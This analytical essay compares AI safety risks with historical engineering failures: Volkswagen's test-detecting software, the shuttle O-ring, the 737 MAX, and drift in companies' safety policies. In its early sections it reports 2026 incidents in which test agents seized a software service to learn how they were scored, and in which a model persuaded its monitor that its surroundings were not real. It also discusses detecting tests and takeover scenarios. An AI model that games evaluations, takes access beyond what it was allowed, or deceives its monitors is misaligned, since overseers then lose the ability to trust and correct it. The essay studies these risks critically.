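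Computer security has always had to deal with opponents who search for gaps, and banks require two signatures to protect themselves against dishonest employees. With AI, the opponent can be the product itself, which is new. Safety engineers do not normally have to plan for equipment that tries to get around its own safety controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to catch dangerous behaviour early. They give the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal, they write, its developers would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with anything important.

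OpenAI's staff knew by 5 July 2026 that agents had taken control of a software service, yet they restarted the tests two days later. Admittedly, this was a research test, not a product that a cautious customer had to approve. The agents' actions also seem to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear AI that has lasting goals of its own. But the incident is evidence that bad behaviour does not reliably lead to a redesign.

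### A system that recognises tests

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during tests, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and for the people who had approved it. An AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. The 2026 incidents show that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it classifies its surroundings as real. Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation, which is the opposite of the mistake people usually fear, and in Anthropic's reruns it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

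If a model can distinguish tests from real use, good test results show much less about how it will behave in real use, however many there are. They show how it behaves when it identifies a situation as a test or can't distinguish the two. Similarly, Volkswagen's cars would have appeared clean in any number of laboratory tests.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by testing its cars on the road, and developers can similarly monitor their AI models in use. Monitoring works for frequent, minor faults, but it is a poor way to discover a rare fault that does enormous damage the first time it occurs.

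Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine the inside of a model, which helps them detect it. They add that how much this helps depends on the system's design and on how much developers invest in the methods. One of Anthropic's monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning and accepted its argument that nothing around it was real. Volkswagen's regulators did not face this problem, because a car cannot persuade the equipment that measures its emissions.

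### Many identical copies

Every copy of a model has the same flaws, just as every early 737 MAX had the same flight-control software. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw makes all the copies fail. The usual remedy is to use backups that differ from one another, which for AI means not relying on a second copy of a model to supervise the first.

Shared software also has an advantage. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw every copy at once, whereas Boeing's customers had to update each aircraft.

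That advantage disappears if somebody steals the model or publishes it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that anyone can then copy it, and the developer can't get it back. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX because it knew who operated the aircraft, but nobody knows who holds every copy of a leaked file. Computer viruses have posed the same problem for decades, so it is not new, but few earlier products with serious accident risks posed it.

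### AI that builds AI

Programmers have long used programs to produce other programs. A compiler, for example, translates code written by people into instructions for a computer. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that someone could alter a compiler so that it secretly added a back door to other programs. The compiler would also pass the alteration on to new versions of itself, and a programmer reading its source code would find nothing wrong.

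AI now does much more of this work. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has written about 90% of its own code. The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years AI will be improving itself in a loop that produces far more capable models. It disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about speed. Neither side expects a sudden jump, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, while the AI Futures Project expects very steep growth.

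The speed of AI development matters because organisations are slow to act on warnings about known hazards. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer a report that described the danger at Three Mile Island, and TEPCO was still waiting for expert advice almost three years after its calculation. If a new model arrives every few months, a warning about one model may reach the right person only after a more capable model has replaced it. In a similar but smaller case, the AI Security Institute kept relying on its experience with older models after more capable ones had arrived.

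This is an old problem happening faster. It would become a new kind of problem if people could no longer check the work themselves. Engineers who did not trust the booster joint could at least measure it themselves. If only AI can understand the design of the next model, its developers will have to rely on AI to check whether the design is safe.

### A first failure too large to learn from

Barkett and colleagues point out that after each disaster they studied, investigators could work out what had happened and recommend changes. They fear that a large AI failure might leave nobody able to do so. There would be no inquiry, for example, after one ending of the scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, in which, according to Prospect, an AI kills most of humanity with a biological weapon.

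Nuclear weapons have posed this problem since the 1940s. Governments cannot wait for an all-out nuclear war to learn how to prevent one, so they study false alarms and near misses. A long record without a disaster is also weak evidence of safety. By the method used for the shuttle's 24 flights, ten years without a catastrophe are consistent with a yearly risk as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

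Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a capable AI acts against its developers' intentions on a huge scale, a "speculative" risk. They think the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with an analyst's estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening within a decade, which more observations are unlikely to resolve. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that misalignment is more like nuclear war.

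Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their distinction is a better argument for research than for waiting. A 2% chance of a collision is worth preparing for until the measurements arrive. Astronomers could measure the asteroid without making it more dangerous, but AI developers may have to build more capable models to learn how they behave.

Smaller accidents may also come first and teach developers enough. The 2026 breaches led them to change their procedures within weeks. How much that helps depends on whether lessons from today's models apply to much more capable ones. No earlier accident can settle that question, so this is the hardest of the six claimed novelties to assess from precedent.

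### Do safety policies follow evidence or competitors?

Barkett and colleagues concede that, on the evidence so far, AI companies may be drifting or may be learning and adapting under difficult conditions. They propose testing this by examining how companies revise their published safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and the thresholds at which a model's abilities trigger extra precautions should become clearer or stricter. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitors' actions, and the language should become more permissive.

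The test is easier to judge on a case whose outcome we know. In late 1982, new tests confirmed that the shuttle's secondary O-ring could fail, and within months NASA reclassified the joint and waived its own requirement. This revision would count as learning if judged only by its timing, because it followed new safety information. But it would count as drift if we also considered its direction, since NASA relaxed a rule after getting bad news. A test based only on timing would therefore fail to identify drift in the case from which Vaughan developed the theory.

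Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a Semafor article from that month, reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is more permissive on this point and refers to competitors, so it fits both predictions for drift.

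But it also fits a deliberate decision to accept a risk. If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, the pause might slow the most cautious company without making anyone safer. A company that reasons this way still recognises the danger. NASA's managers relaxed their rule because they had come to believe the joint was safe enough, while a developer might relax its own because it thinks keeping the rule would achieve little. The test has no category for this second motive, and both motives would produce similar wording.

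By this test, OpenAI's record is mixed. In April 2025 it revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Barkett and colleagues call this a competitive-adjustment provision. It counts as drift, though OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective. In 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company told staff to pause work after a serious alert unless they could quickly show that the alert was false. That change counts as learning because it was stricter and followed new safety information.

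Each additional case would add little evidence, because competitors act so often that almost any revision will follow a move by one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals release major models at random, on average once every three weeks. The chance of at least one release in the 30 days before any given date is then 76% (1 − e^(−30/21)). Even if drift guaranteed a release in the 30 days before every revision, it would take 11 such revisions in a row to make the record 20 times as likely under drift as under coincidence (0.76 to the 11th power is 0.049). Only a few companies publish such policies, and their revisions are not independent because they read one another's policies.

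Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing the revisions with accounts from former OpenAI employees, several of whom have described falling standards. These accounts are valuable because the employees saw decisions that outsiders did not. But people who leave in protest are more likely to testify than satisfied employees who stay, so the evidence is lopsided in the same way as a collection of accident reports.

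A written policy is also an imperfect guide to what an organisation will do, as NASA's repeated waivers showed. In the summer of 2026, about five months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks because of the breaches.
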